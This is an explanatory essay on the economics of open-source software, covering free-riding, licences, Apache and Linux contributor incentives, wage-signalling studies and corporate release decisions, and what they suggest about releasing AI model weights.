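# The economics of open-source software as a precedent for releasing AI model weights

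## Why free software is an economic puzzle, and what open weights are

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute its source code, the text that programmers write. Linux, an operating system, is the best-known example. Some AI developers now do something similar by publishing their models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run a model, for anyone to download. In both cases, somebody bears the cost of making something that others use for free. Since the late 1990s, economists have studied who pays for open-source software, what they get back, and how much the software is worth to everyone else.

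### Public goods and free-riding

Suppose that 1,000 people would each gain $100 from a program that costs $20,000 to write. Their combined gain would be $100,000, so the program is worth writing. No single user would pay $20,000 to gain $100, but if each paid $20, everyone would come out ahead. However, if the finished program will be free to all, a user who pays nothing gets the same program as one who pays. Each person therefore does better to wait for others to pay, unless their own $20 decides whether the program gets written, which it rarely will among 1,000 people. If enough of them wait, nobody writes the program and the group misses out on a net gain of $80,000.

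Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from a good without helping to pay for it. It is the standard problem with public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others, and which it is hard to stop anyone from using. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement as well for ten people as for one, and it can't be switched off only for those who paid no tax.

Code is nonrival by nature, since a copy costs almost nothing and takes nothing from whoever holds the original. But its owner can choose whether to exclude people who don't pay. A company can keep its source code secret and distribute only the compiled version, which computers can run but people can hardly read, and it can use copyright to stop buyers from passing on copies. Exclusion solves the funding problem. A seller who charges the 1,000 users $50 each collects $50,000, which is more than enough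 to cover the cost.

Charging for the program also wastes some of its value. If 600 users instead valued it at $150 and the other 400 at $25, the total would still be $100,000. The seller would earn the most by charging $150, which would bring in $90,000, because a price low enough for everybody would bring in only $25,000. So 400 people would go without a program that would cost next to nothing to give them, and $10,000 of benefit would be lost. Free release avoids that loss but still leaves the question of who pays the $20,000.

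In *Economic Perspectives on Open Source*, the economists Lerner and Tirole asked why thousands of skilled programmers would contribute to a public good without pay. They doubted that altruism could explain much. Many beneficiaries are prosperous individuals or Fortune 500 companies, and nobody had shown why altruism should play a major part in software when it had not done so in other industries.

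The obvious alternative explanation is private gain. Writing free code can show employers and investors an ability they could not otherwise observe, which economists call career signalling. A company can also give one product away to sell more of a complement, a product that people want more of when the first becomes cheaper. For example, a company that sells servers can give away an operating system. Or it can use a free product to weaken a rival that charges for a similar one. This can commoditize the rival's product, which means that competing suppliers make it so widely available that its price falls towards the cost of supplying it.

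These returns are separate from what users gain. A company that expects to earn $30,000 from the program's existence will pay the whole $20,000, even though the 1,000 users contribute nothing. If its expected return drops to $15,000, it will stop paying, even though the users would still gain $100,000.

### Permissive and copyleft licences

Giving code away requires a licence, because copyright covers a program as soon as it is written and nobody else may copy it without permission. For a long time programmers did without licences. Lerner and Tirole describe how universities and corporate laboratories shared code informally through the 1960s and 1970s, until AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories had developed the Unix operating system, began in the early 1980s to enforce the rights it claimed over Unix. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, responded by founding the Free Software Foundation, which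 introduced the General Public License, or GPL.

The GPL is a copyleft licence. Anyone may use and change the code, but whoever distributes a changed version must publish its source under the same terms, including any separately written code mixed into it. Permissive licences, such as the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, don't have this condition. A company may put permissively licensed code in a product whose own source stays secret, as long as it keeps the copyright notice and meets a few other light requirements.

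The choice of licence affects who will contribute. Under a permissive licence, a competitor can take the code, improve it and sell the improved version without giving anything back. Copyleft prevents this for software that the competitor distributes, but it deters companies that want to combine shared code with their own secret code. According to Lerner and Tirole, the looser terms gained ground in the 1990s because a "pragmatist" wing of the movement wanted commercial firms to serve users whom volunteers had neglected. In 1995 Debian, a group that distributes Linux, wrote guidelines that allowed shared and secret code to be combined. These became the basis of the Open Source Definition, which admits both kinds of licence and is now maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative. The definition says that a licence may not rule out particular fields of use, however objectionable, a rule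 that became awkward once AI developers started borrowing the vocabulary of open source.

### Training, weights, fine-tuning and inference

A language model consists of two files, according to the simplified account in Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* One is a small program that lays out a calculation, and the other is a much larger file of the numbers used in it, called weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains in lay terms that an entry in the larger file might specify that matrix number 5 in layer 3 holds the values 0.1, 1.2 and so on, and that a large model has billions of such values.

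Training starts with more or less arbitrary numbers as the model's weights. A computer takes a passage of text, uses the current weights to predict the next word, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across enormous quantities of text for weeks or months, at high cost. Engineers choose the data, the layout of the calculation and the training method, but not the individual weights.

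Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a particular use. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters, which changes the model's existing weights and costs far less than training a new model. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and every run uses computing power.

Weights, like code, are nonrival because a million people can hold copies of one file, but inference is rival because a chip that is busy with one person's question is not available for another's. This difference matters most for the largest models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any ordinary computer. Most people who want to use it must pay a host, a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it. IBM's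 Granite models, with 30 billion weights or fewer, are small enough for a company to run on its own machines. Users have to pay for computing in both cases, even though the weights are free.

A developer can also exclude people from weights, and more easily than from most software, by keeping the file on its own servers and selling answers, so that customers never hold a copy. A model kept this way is called closed, while an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Developers move between the two. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and published the weights nine months later, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, and released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, treats closing a model as a way to create scarcity that vendors can make money from. Of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking in 2026,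 51% were open in some way.

That share is surprisingly high for products so expensive to make. RedMonk quoted Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business, making the commercial objection in 2025: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

### How open weights fall short of open source

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) explains that someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model on local hardware and pay only for the machine and the electricity, hire a host to run it, or fine-tune it on private data without sending the data to anyone. The download does not include what the developer used to make the model.

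The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in late 2024. The definition extends the freedoms of open-source software (to use, study, modify and share) to AI models, and lists what a developer must release so that people can exercise them. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, and "data information", which describes the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This description must explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and must list the data that others can download or buy. The developer does not have to release data that it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records.

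The security technologist Bruce Schneier objected to that last allowance in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, calling the definition terrible. He argued that a neural network's training data are its source code, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative rejects the claim that training data are equivalent to source code. It argues that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the original data, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained wholly on shareable material.

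Whether the weights are enough depends on what a person wants to do with the model. Someone adapting it to legal drafting needs only the weights and some legal documents. Someone checking whether the questions in an exam it passed were in its training data, or removing a corrupt source and training again, needs the data or something very close to them. The Open Source Initiative's own favourite example also required the data. Researchers working with OLMo, a model from the non-profit institute Ai2, inserted new information into the training data and observed how the model retained or lost it. They could do this only because Ai2 had published the full dataset and copies of the model from intermediate stages of training. Schneier has the stronger argument on this point, though his standard would also rule out a carefully documented medical model that no hospital could lawfully release in full.

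The dispute makes no difference to the best-known releases, because they fail even the more lenient test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A separate count of 68 models in May 2026 by Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk, reported in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, found that 40 were not closed, but none of those qualified as open-source AI. Some models do qualify. When volunteers tried out the definition, they passed OLMo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5, and failed Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral.

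A familiar licence can hide the gap between open weights and open source. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, as of January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licences, including 223 models under Apache 2.0. Such a licence lets people do what they like with the weights, but it does not oblige the developer to publish the training code or describe the data. Another 17.8% had custom licences that restrict use. Models under these licences would fail the Open Source Initiative's test even if their developers published everything else.

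If the developers of an open-source program abandon it, outsiders can start a fork, a separate version that continues from a copy of the same source code the developers had. Outsiders who have only a model's weights can keep fine-tuning them, but to build a successor from scratch they would have to recreate the missing data and training code and pay for their own training run.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

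Software licences work because the law treats code as a copyrightable text. No court has settled whether weights are copyrightable too. Henderson and Lemley think that in the United States they probably are not. The US Copyright Office requires a human author who controlled and formed the work, but an automated process determines the values of the weights. American copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights look functional in this sense. They acknowledge the counterargument that copying a compiled program counts as infringement even though no human can read it. But a compiled program, unlike weights, is a translation of something a person wrote.

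Elsewhere, developers may be able to protect their models under laws other than copyright. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment protecting a model belonging to Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister service, under unfair competition law but not under copyright, according to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). In the European Union, the commentary from Wolters Kluwer suggests that weights might qualify for the special right that protects databases for 15 years. That right is available only to makers based in the EU, and it rewards investment in collecting existing material rather than creating new material, so it fits weights poorly because training creates them.

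If weights have no copyright, a permissive licence loses little, since people could copy the file anyway. Copyleft and restrictions on use become harder to enforce. A developer might still enforce its terms as a contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, which may not include someone who got the file from a third party. Chae and colleagues point out that copyleft would be hard to apply to models even with copyright, because it is unclear whether a fine-tuned version, the model's outputs, or another model trained on those outputs counts as a derived work. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, tried to reduce the uncertainty in May 2026 with a permissive licence called OpenMDW 1.1. A developer who uses it grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights together, so users need not work out which of them exist.

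This uncertainty affects the decision to publish weights at all. A software company can publish its source code and still use copyright to enforce its license terms. An AI developer may have only secrecy to protect its weights, and publishing them ends that protection. The developer can still keep its next model closed, but it may have no legal means of controlling copies of the one it released.

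## The Apache web server: programmers who work unpaid

The simplest way to produce free software is for programmers to write it unpaid, in their own time. The best-studied case is Apache, a web server (a program that sends a site's pages to visitors' browsers). Volunteers released it in 1995, and by 2001 it had 63% of the web server market, according to *Economic Incentives for Participating in Open Source Software Projects* (Hann, Roberts and colleagues, 2002).

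### From shared patches to the leading server

At the start of 1995 the most popular web server was httpd, a free program that Rob McCool had written at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. McCool had left in mid-1994 and development had stalled. According to a history by the Apache HTTP Server Project (2000), many people who ran websites had written their own bug fixes and extensions. In February 1995 two of them, Brian Behlendorf and Cliff Skolnick, set up a mailing list and a shared computer, using bandwidth and disk space that two companies donated. A core group of eight took NCSA's version 1.3, added every published fix and worthwhile improvement they could find, tested the result on their own servers and released it as Apache in April. Apache overtook NCSA's server less than a year after the group formed.

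In a 1999 book quoted in Cybercultural's *1995*, Behlendorf called the project "more an act of self-preservation" than an attempt to build a great server. That motive explains much of the economics. Suppose that a bug costs a site's owner $500 and takes $200 worth of time to fix. The owner will fix it even if nobody else contributes anything. Sharing the patch then takes almost no effort and saves work later, because once the patch is in the official version, the owner need not add it again to each new release. Owners might still hope that someone else will fix the bug first, but they would have to live with it while they waited.

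A few people did most of the work on Apache. *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development*, by Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb, examined Apache's records and found more than 7,000 code contributions from over 400 developers, a count cited by Hann and colleagues. Lerner and Tirole cite the same research for the finding that the top 15 developers made between 83% and 91% of the changes. A much wider group reported problems.

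Apache did not pay its core developers, but many had employers with an interest in the server. The project's October 2001 list of 36 members includes three people at IBM, one at Apple, one at Red Hat and seven at Covalent, a company that sold products based on Apache. Apache had survived the departure of four of its eight founders by then, whereas NCSA's server had stalled when one programmer left. The group had set up the non-profit Apache Software Foundation in 1999 partly so that its projects would outlast any individual volunteer.

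Apache's developers did not mind free-riding. In their history they wrote that they would be happy for software companies to drop their own servers and build on Apache instead. They wanted everyone to use a good free server because that would help stop any one company from controlling the rules by which browsers and servers communicate. They also thought they would have fewer contributors if they charged, because people who pay for software usually aren't willing to fix its bugs.

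### Lerner and Tirole's account of the individual programmer

Lerner and Tirole treat contributing as an ordinary economic choice. A programmer weighs the time it takes, which could have gone into paid work, research or a degree, against immediate and delayed benefits. One immediate benefit is a program that works better for the programmer or the programmer's employer. Another is enjoyment, since an interesting open-source project may be more fun than a routine task at work.

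The delayed benefits are job offers, shares in companies built on open-source software, access to venture capital, and recognition from other programmers. Lerner and Tirole acknowledge that wanting a better job differs from wanting peers' admiration. Someone who cares only about peers may turn down money and try to impress a different audience. But both motives give programmers a reason to show their ability, so Lerner and Tirole group them together as signalling.

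According to economic theory, signalling is a stronger motive when the audience that matters can see the performance, effort has a large effect on the performance, and the performance reveals a lot about the person's talent.

Open code has advantages on all of these. An outsider can read each person's contribution and judge how hard the problem was and how clever the solution is, whereas someone who uses a commercial program can judge only roughly whether it works. An open-source programmer also takes full responsibility for a piece of work, while an employee's results depend partly on a supervisor's decisions. Because open-source projects share a lot of code, what a programmer learns on one is useful on others, which makes it easier to move. Commercial companies can copy some of this, as video game companies do when they list their developers in the credits, but they risk helping competitors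 find their best people. Visibility can also help an employer recruit, which is one reason some AI laboratories publish models.

Closed software has a large advantage because its revenue pays salaries, so signalling has to make up for the pay that open-source programmers give up. Lerner and Tirole expect signalling to attract people to operating systems and programming languages, which other programmers use and can judge. They expect it to do less for easy-to-use interfaces, technical support and compatibility with older versions, which mainly help less expert users. Signalling also requires an audience, so a project's success may depend on whether programmers expect others to join.

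As evidence, they point out that Apache credits every contributor on its website, even those who only report a problem, and that companies such as IBM hired many contributors into their own Apache teams. The founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had all shown their talent in open source before they raised money. These examples show that contributing can lead to a good job, but not how often it does, because they leave out the contributors who got nothing.

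### What programmers said about their motives

Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, asked programmers why they contributed to open-source projects. In October 2001 and April 2002 they emailed developers on SourceForge, a site that hosted such projects, leaving out projects that had no code yet or only one developer. About a third replied, for a total of 684 respondents from 287 projects. Each respondent could choose up to three reasons for contributing to a particular project. The table shows the percentage who chose each of the main reasons.

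| Reason for contributing | All | Volunteers | Paid contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the software for work | 34 | 19 | 56 |
| Needs the software outside work | 30 | 37 | 19 |
| Finds the code intellectually stimulating to write | 45 | 46 | 43 |
| Wants to improve programming skills | 41 | 46 | 33 |
| Believes source code should be open | 33 | 35 | 31 |
| Feels an obligation to give something back | 29 | 30 | 27 |
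| Wants to enhance professional status | 18 | 14 | 23 |
| Wants a better reputation among open-source developers | 11 | 12 | 10 |

The two reasons closest to signalling ranked near the bottom, while 59% of respondents needed the software for some purpose. This counts against Lerner and Tirole's explanation, but less than it seems to, because better skills can also lead to better pay and people may prefer to describe themselves as curious rather than ambitious. Lakhani and Wolf found that feeling creative had the strongest association with hours spent on a project. The minority who cared about reputation also worked somewhat longer, other things being equal. That association was about a third as strong, but still statistically significant. All the factors together accounted for only 18% of the variation in hours.

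The survey also shows that many contributors were paid indirectly. Although 87% of respondents received no direct payment for the project, 38% worked on it during office hours with their supervisor's knowledge. Lakhani and Wolf classed this group as paid, along with those who were paid directly, for a total of about 40% of the sample. Paid contributors spent an average of 17.7 hours a week on open-source projects, compared with 11.7 for volunteers. Another 17% of respondents worked on their project in office hours without telling their supervisor, so some employers unknowingly paid for the work.

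### Whether employers pay for Apache rank

Wages can be used to test programmers' motives without relying on what they say about them. Apache suits this test because its contributors earn ranks. A contributor becomes a developer when the project accepts their patch. A developer who makes good contributions over a long period may become a committer, who can change the official code directly, and a few committers join the foundation's board or the committees that manage projects. Existing members decide on promotions by judging the person's work.

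Hann and colleagues (2002) surveyed contributors to three Apache projects and analysed the replies of 137 who earned their income in the United States. They compared pay in 2000 with rank and number of contributions in 1999, adjusting for education, experience, a change of job and the type of employer. People ranked committer or above earned about 29% more than the others. Pay did not vary significantly with the number of contributions.

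That comparison cannot rule out selection, because the people who became committers may have been better programmers whom employers would have paid more anyway. *Economic Returns to Open Source Participation* (Hann, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) partly addressed this by following 147 people for at least two years each between 1999 and 2002. Its method in effect compares each person's pay before and after a promotion, so fixed traits such as intelligence cancel out. By this measure, committers earned 14% more than people without a rank, and members of management committees and above earned 29% more. *All Are Not Equal* (Hann, Roberts and Slaughter, 2013) followed Apache programmers over six years and put the gain from rank at up to 18%.

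Hann and colleagues think that signalling explains these results better than skill does. If employers were rewarding what people learned from writing Apache code, pay should rise with the amount they wrote. In the study of 147 people, pay did not rise with lines of code, share of all contributions or time spent, but it did rise with rank, which an employer can easily check. Employers would have learned nothing new from a promotion if they had already known how good these people were.

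The argument is good but not conclusive. Lines of code are a poor measure of learning, since a programmer may learn more from a difficult ten-line fix than from a thousand routine lines. A programmer who improves quickly may also win promotion at Apache and a raise at work in the same year, and comparing people with their earlier selves does not rule this out. The result also depends on the members of a small sample who changed rank within a few years. A company that builds products on Apache may also pay extra for a committer because a committer can put changes into the official code, which is useful even if the rank is no evidence of talent. Roy Fielding, who was Apache's chairman, co-wrote the 2002 and 2008 papers.

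Contributing without earning a rank seems to bring no raise. Hann and colleagues found no significant difference in pay between people with the lowest rank and people with none. Bitzer, Geishecker and Schröder (2017), in *Is there a wage premium for volunteer OSS engagement?*, found no wage premium for volunteers in general, even though some 70% of contributors believed the work helped their careers. They argue that employers can't infer much from volunteering because so many people do it for fun or out of altruism. Selection may also work against a premium, since Bitzer and Geishecker (2010), in *Who contributes voluntarily to OSS?*, found that among German IT employees, university dropouts were especially likely to contribute.

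These findings are compatible. Employers appear to value the judgement of Apache's senior members but care little whether someone has simply contributed. Signalling therefore cannot explain why hundreds of people sent Apache a patch or two, but it may help explain why the small core who wrote most of the code stayed for years.

### Activity before a change of job

If programmers contribute to impress employers, they should contribute more when they are looking for work. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck tested this in *Career Concerns As Public Good* (2024), using data from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They identified 22,896 users who moved to another city between 2015 and 2021, of whom 7,211 changed employer at about the same time. Moving disrupts anyone's routine, so they compared those who changed employer with those who moved for other reasons. They counted the changes that users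 made to public projects they worked on alone, because a recruiter can credit the whole project to one person.

During the job search period, job movers were about 12% more active than would be expected from the comparison group. If programmers change jobs every three years, this extra work amounts to 4.9% of all open-source activity. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck regard their estimate as a lower bound, because people also care about their careers between job searches, and some of the comparison group probably changed jobs without updating their profiles.

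The extra work went mainly into web development, data engineering and the best-paid programming languages. This pattern is consistent with signalling, but also with practice, since people who want a job using a well-paid language have good reason to learn it before the interview. Other users bookmarked and copied these projects less than usual. Many job seekers seem to have written work samples that few others needed, whereas Apache's developers fixed a server that millions of people relied on. The public benefits somewhat from the career motive, but less than the rise in activity suggests.

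### Need, identity and reciprocity

User need explains Apache's beginnings better than signalling does. The founders ran their sites on a server that its makers had stopped improving, and most of Lakhani and Wolf's respondents also needed the software they worked on. But need alone does not explain why some Apache contributors stayed to review other people's patches, when most fixed their own problem and left.

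Programmers may work unpaid partly because they identify with the hacker community ("hacker" in the older sense of an enthusiastic programmer). In Lakhani and Wolf's survey, 83% agreed at least somewhat that this community was a primary source of their identity. However, everyone in the sample was already listed as a developer on a project, so some may have come to identify with the community because they had worked in it.

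Reciprocity is the wish to give something back for software one has used for free. Lakhani and Wolf grouped respondents by their combinations of motives, and one group, 19% of the sample, stood out because 83% of its members felt this obligation. The wish to reciprocate could also have influenced Apache's founders, who had received NCSA's server for free. It weakens the temptation to free-ride but does not remove it, since most users of free software never contribute code.

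Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh, who study innovation, combined several of these motives in what they called the "private-collective" model. Anyone can download the finished program, but only those who write part of it enjoy the writing, learn from other programmers' comments, and get a solution that exactly fits their own problem. A programmer may therefore do better by contributing than by waiting for others to write the code. The model explains well why individuals contribute instead of free riding, but it allows for almost any motive, so a survey could hardly prove it wrong. A review by von Krogh et al. (2012), *Motivation and Social Practice in OSS Development*, concluded that research on motives had still not explained why open-source developers produce high-quality software when they do.

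### AI coding tools and the value of the signal

The data in the wage studies and the GitHub study end by March 2021, before AI coding tools came into wide use, so they cannot show how much a public contribution was worth to a job seeker in 2025 or 2026. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck cite some early evidence that AI has affected a related kind of volunteering. Research from 2023 found that language models had reduced contributions to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions for free.

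Lerner and Tirole's conditions suggest that if a model may have written the code in a public project, employers can still see the project but learn less from it about the talent of the person whose name is on it. The solo projects that job seekers post on GitHub should lose the most value as signals. A rank like Apache's committer should keep more of its value, because it depends on months of discussion and judgement in front of other experts.

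The tools also reduce the effort of writing patches more than the effort of checking them. Under the rules Apache described in 2000, a code change usually needed three votes in favour and no vetoes from active members. If patches become plentiful, reviewers' time becomes the scarce contribution, and reviewing brings less public credit than writing patches.

### Work that one person can finish and sign

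Whatever their motives, volunteers need pieces of work small enough for one person to finish. Lerner and Tirole say that a project must divide into parts that people can work on with little contact. Apache's work was divided this way from the start, because each patch was a small, separate piece. Dividing the work became easier in 1995, when Robert Thau, one of the founders, redesigned the server so that people could add features as separate modules. Each piece must also be useful or interesting enough to justify one person's time. Volunteers who want to signal their skill also need others to see what they did, and Apache kept a public list of who had contributed each patch.

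Someone also has to supply a first version. Lerner and Tirole argue that a project's leader must produce enough code to show that the idea works, while leaving hard problems for others to solve. Apache's founders began with a working server that McCool had written at a university centre, so the volunteers didn't have to produce the first version themselves.

Finally, the tools must be cheap. Apache's developers wrote code on their own computers and sent it to a mailing list, so a patch mainly took time. Volunteers can improve a trained model in the same way, but training a frontier model is a single, very large expense that someone must pay before volunteers have anything to improve.

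## Linux and Android: companies that pay for software they give away

Linux began much as Apache did. Linus Torvalds released the first version in 1991, only a few tens of thousands of lines long, and asked other programmers to help add what was missing. Companies now pay for most of the work, although they can't charge for the code itself and many of them compete with one another.

### Who pays for the Linux kernel

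The kernel is the core of Linux, the part that controls the hardware and shares processor time and memory among programs. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the news site LWN, counts who contributed to each release. *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) reports 14,251 changes by 2,362 developers in version 7.0, which came out in April 2026. People with no employer made 4.2% of the changes, and Corbet could not establish who, if anyone, employed the developers who made another 11.7%. So employers or clients paid for somewhere between 84% and 96% of the changes. The previous release was similar, with 3.9% from people without an employer and 9.8% unknown (Corbet, 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*).

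Volunteers' share of kernel work fell from 15% to 6% in the years after version 2.6.20 was released in 2007, according to the Linux Foundation's *Jonathan Corbet on Linux Kernel Contributions, Community, and Core Needs*. A later Linux Foundation report put the share at 8.2% and said the decline was likely because kernel developers are scarce, so anyone who can write good patches soon gets a job offer. This is an example of career signalling. Volunteers who get hired this way stay with the project but are then counted as employees.

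The growing number of authors with no known employer may mean that new volunteers are joining. Version 7.0 had 489 first-time contributors, and Corbet suspects that quite a few of them used AI tools to find bugs and write patches they could not have produced alone. Only 31 changes were labeled as AI-assisted, but he thinks many contributors leave out the label.

The ten companies that contributed the most changes to version 7.0 earn their money in various ways.

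| Company | Share of changes (%) | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 10.8 | Processors |
| Google | 7.5 | Advertising and cloud computing |
| AMD | 6.6 | Processors and graphics chips |
| Red Hat | 6.5 | Support for Linux and related software |
| Qualcomm | 5.6 | Chips for phones |
| Meta | 3.0 | Advertising |
| SUSE | 2.5 | Support for Linux and related software |
| Oracle | 2.1 | Databases and cloud computing |
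| Huawei | 2.0 | Telecoms equipment and phones |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | Graphics and AI chips |

Seven chip companies among the twenty largest contributors together made 30% of the changes. Much of the code such companies write is drivers, which let Linux operate particular devices. AMD accounted for 17.2% of all the lines changed in version 7.0, and the largest single contribution went into the driver for its own graphics chips. That driver is of little use to anyone without an AMD chip. Nobody else would gain as much from it as AMD, so AMD has no reason to wait for someone else to write it.

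### IBM and Red Hat

In December 2000 IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, said the company would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. IBM sold servers, databases and consulting, and customers who saved money on an operating system had more left to spend on these. But some of the customers who moved to Linux would otherwise have paid for AIX, IBM's own version of Unix.

Red Hat built its business on software that its customers could get for free. It combines the Linux kernel with many other free programs, tests that they work together, issues security fixes for years and helps when something breaks. Businesses pay for this by subscription. Lerner and Tirole use Red Hat as their example of a company that sells what the open-source community does not supply efficiently. The more people use Linux, the more support Red Hat can sell, so it has a reason to pay programmers to improve Linux.

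Investors valued Red Hat at $17 billion in December 1999, near the peak of the internet boom, and at far less soon afterwards. But the business lasted, and in 2018 Red Hat announced that IBM had agreed to buy it for $190 a share, or about $34 billion. Any competitor could have copied most of Red Hat's code for free, so IBM must have been paying mainly for customers, engineers and a trusted name. When the purchase closed in July 2019, IBM (2019) promised to preserve Red Hat's "independence and neutrality". The promise mattered commercially because Red Hat also worked with IBM's competitors. IBM and Red Hat together made 8.3% of the changes in version 7.0 of the Linux kernel, more than any other company except Intel.

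Red Hat had trouble with free-riders. Other groups rebuilt its main product from the published source code and offered the result free or with cheaper support. In 2023 Red Hat stopped publishing the exact source of that product and began giving it only to customers. The GPL allows this because a distributor has to provide the source only to people who receive the program. Red Hat continued to publish a development version that is slightly ahead of the paid one.

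### What a free operating system is worth to a server company

Suppose buyers will pay up to $1,000 for a server and its operating system together. If the operating system sells for $300, a server company can charge at most $700 for the server. The server costs $600 to make, so the company's margin is at most $100. If the operating system becomes free, the company can charge up to $1,000 and its maximum margin rises to $400, because the $300 that buyers used to spend on the operating system can now go to the server company.

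The company will keep that money only if buyers can't get an equivalent server elsewhere. If it charges $1,000, a competitor with an equivalent machine can win its customers by charging $990. The two keep undercutting each other until the price is close to the $600 it costs to make a server. With competition like this, buyers would have paid a total of $900 for a server and a $300 operating system. With a free operating system they pay $600, so the whole saving goes to them rather than to the server companies.

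VA Linux sold servers designed to run Linux, and in December 1999 investors valued it at $10 billion. But larger manufacturers could put the same free operating system on similar machines, and many of VA Linux's customers were internet start-ups that failed when the boom ended. VA Linux stopped making hardware in 2001.

Companies in a competitive market can still gain if the lower total price brings in new customers. For example, competition might hold the margin at $50 on a server that sells for $650. Suppose 10,000 potential buyers value the server and operating system at $1,000, and another 5,000 value them at $800. With a $300 operating system, the total price is $950 and only the first group buys. With a free one, it is $650 and all 15,000 buy. The server companies together earn an extra $250,000, or $50 on each of the 5,000 additional sales. The original buyers save $3 million, twelve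 times as much. So companies that sell a complement can have a sound reason to pay for free software even when most of its value goes to users.

Lerner and Tirole apply similar reasoning to Intel. If Linux replaced Windows on personal computers, the computers would be cheaper and Intel could sell more chips at the same prices. It would change its prices only if that earned even more, so its profits would rise either way.

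### The release test

According to Lerner and Tirole, it can make sense for a company to open its code when the extra profit on complements makes up for the profit it could have earned from the code itself. The full comparison, or release test, also counts the cost of building the product and the effect on competitors. Building a product in order to give it away pays if:

*added profit on complements > cost of building + profit on lost sales + help given to rivals*

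Suppose a server company is considering spending $20 million on a new operating system to give away. It expects to earn an extra $50 million in profit on servers. It will lose $15 million in profit on an older operating system that customers stop buying, and another $5 million in server profit to rivals that use the free system. The costs total $40 million, so the company gains $10 million. If the extra profit on servers were only $35 million, the company would lose $5 million and should not build the system.

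The answer changes if the company needs the new operating system for its own data centres. It will then spend the $20 million on building it whether or not it releases the code, so that cost no longer counts against release. The remaining cost is $20 million in lost sales and help to rivals, which even the lower gain of $35 million justifies. The same reasoning applies to code that a company has already written, although the company must still count the cost of maintaining it in public. Meta can make this argument for releasing AI models because it builds them for use in its own services. Nvidia has a complement to sell, the chips that models run on.

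A company may also have few sales to lose. Lerner and Tirole think companies are most tempted to release code when they are too small to compete in a market or are about to be driven out of it. When Netscape opened part of its web browser's code in 1998, Microsoft was already giving away a competing browser. Hewlett-Packard had a clearer complement to sell. It released a linker, a tool that joins pieces of compiled code into a working program, to help Linux run on its own line of processors.

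Netscape's experience is also a warning against counting on free labour. In the first year, outside developers made only about two dozen postings to the project. The parts of the browser's code depended heavily on one another, so outsiders could not easily work on just one. Netscape had also proposed a licence that would have let it use volunteers' work in closed products.

Studies of companies that release software generally support the complement explanation. Habibi (2025) reviewed this research in *Open Sourcing GPTs* and found that the most common reason given was to attract users to complementary products that the company sells. Habibi's sources for this include a 2008 article by Fosfuri, Giarratana and Luzzi. Other research in the review points to setting a standard, showing technical skill and learning from users' feedback.

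Habibi also found that a language model that scored 10 points higher than the best existing open model, on a 100-point benchmark, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. For-profit developers were less likely than others to release their models, but large technology companies were about 20% more likely to do so than other for-profit developers of similar models. The findings on model quality and company size fit the release test, because a better model would bring in more revenue if the developer sold access to it, and a large company has more products that a widely used model could improve. These are correlations, though, and large companies differ from start-ups in other ways, such as how urgently they need revenue.

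In Habibi's theoretical model, however, a company with few products that can use the software gains little from improving it, so it prefers to charge for it. A company that owns nearly all such products also has little reason to release the software, because outsiders would add little to what its own staff can do. Companies in between have the most to gain from outside help.

### How rivals share the cost

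The release test explains why one company might pay for free software, but a complement usually benefits several companies. Suppose five equal companies share the $250,000 gain in the server example, and a free operating system would cost $120,000 to write. Each company gains $50,000, so none will pay for the system alone. If they split the bill, each pays $24,000 and gains $26,000 after paying. But a company that refuses to pay and gets the system anyway keeps the full $50,000. Lerner and Tirole therefore expected companies to spend little on open source unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium.

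The companies behind Linux formed the Linux Foundation, but its spending accounts for little of the kernel's development. In 2025 it spent $8.4 million of its total of just under $285 million on the kernel, according to Linuxiac's *The Linux Foundation Spent $8.4 Million on the Linux Kernel Project*. Companies contribute far more by paying their own engineers to work on the kernel. Corbet identified 225 employers that contributed to version 7.0. Even Intel, the largest contributor, received about eight changes from others for each one it paid for.

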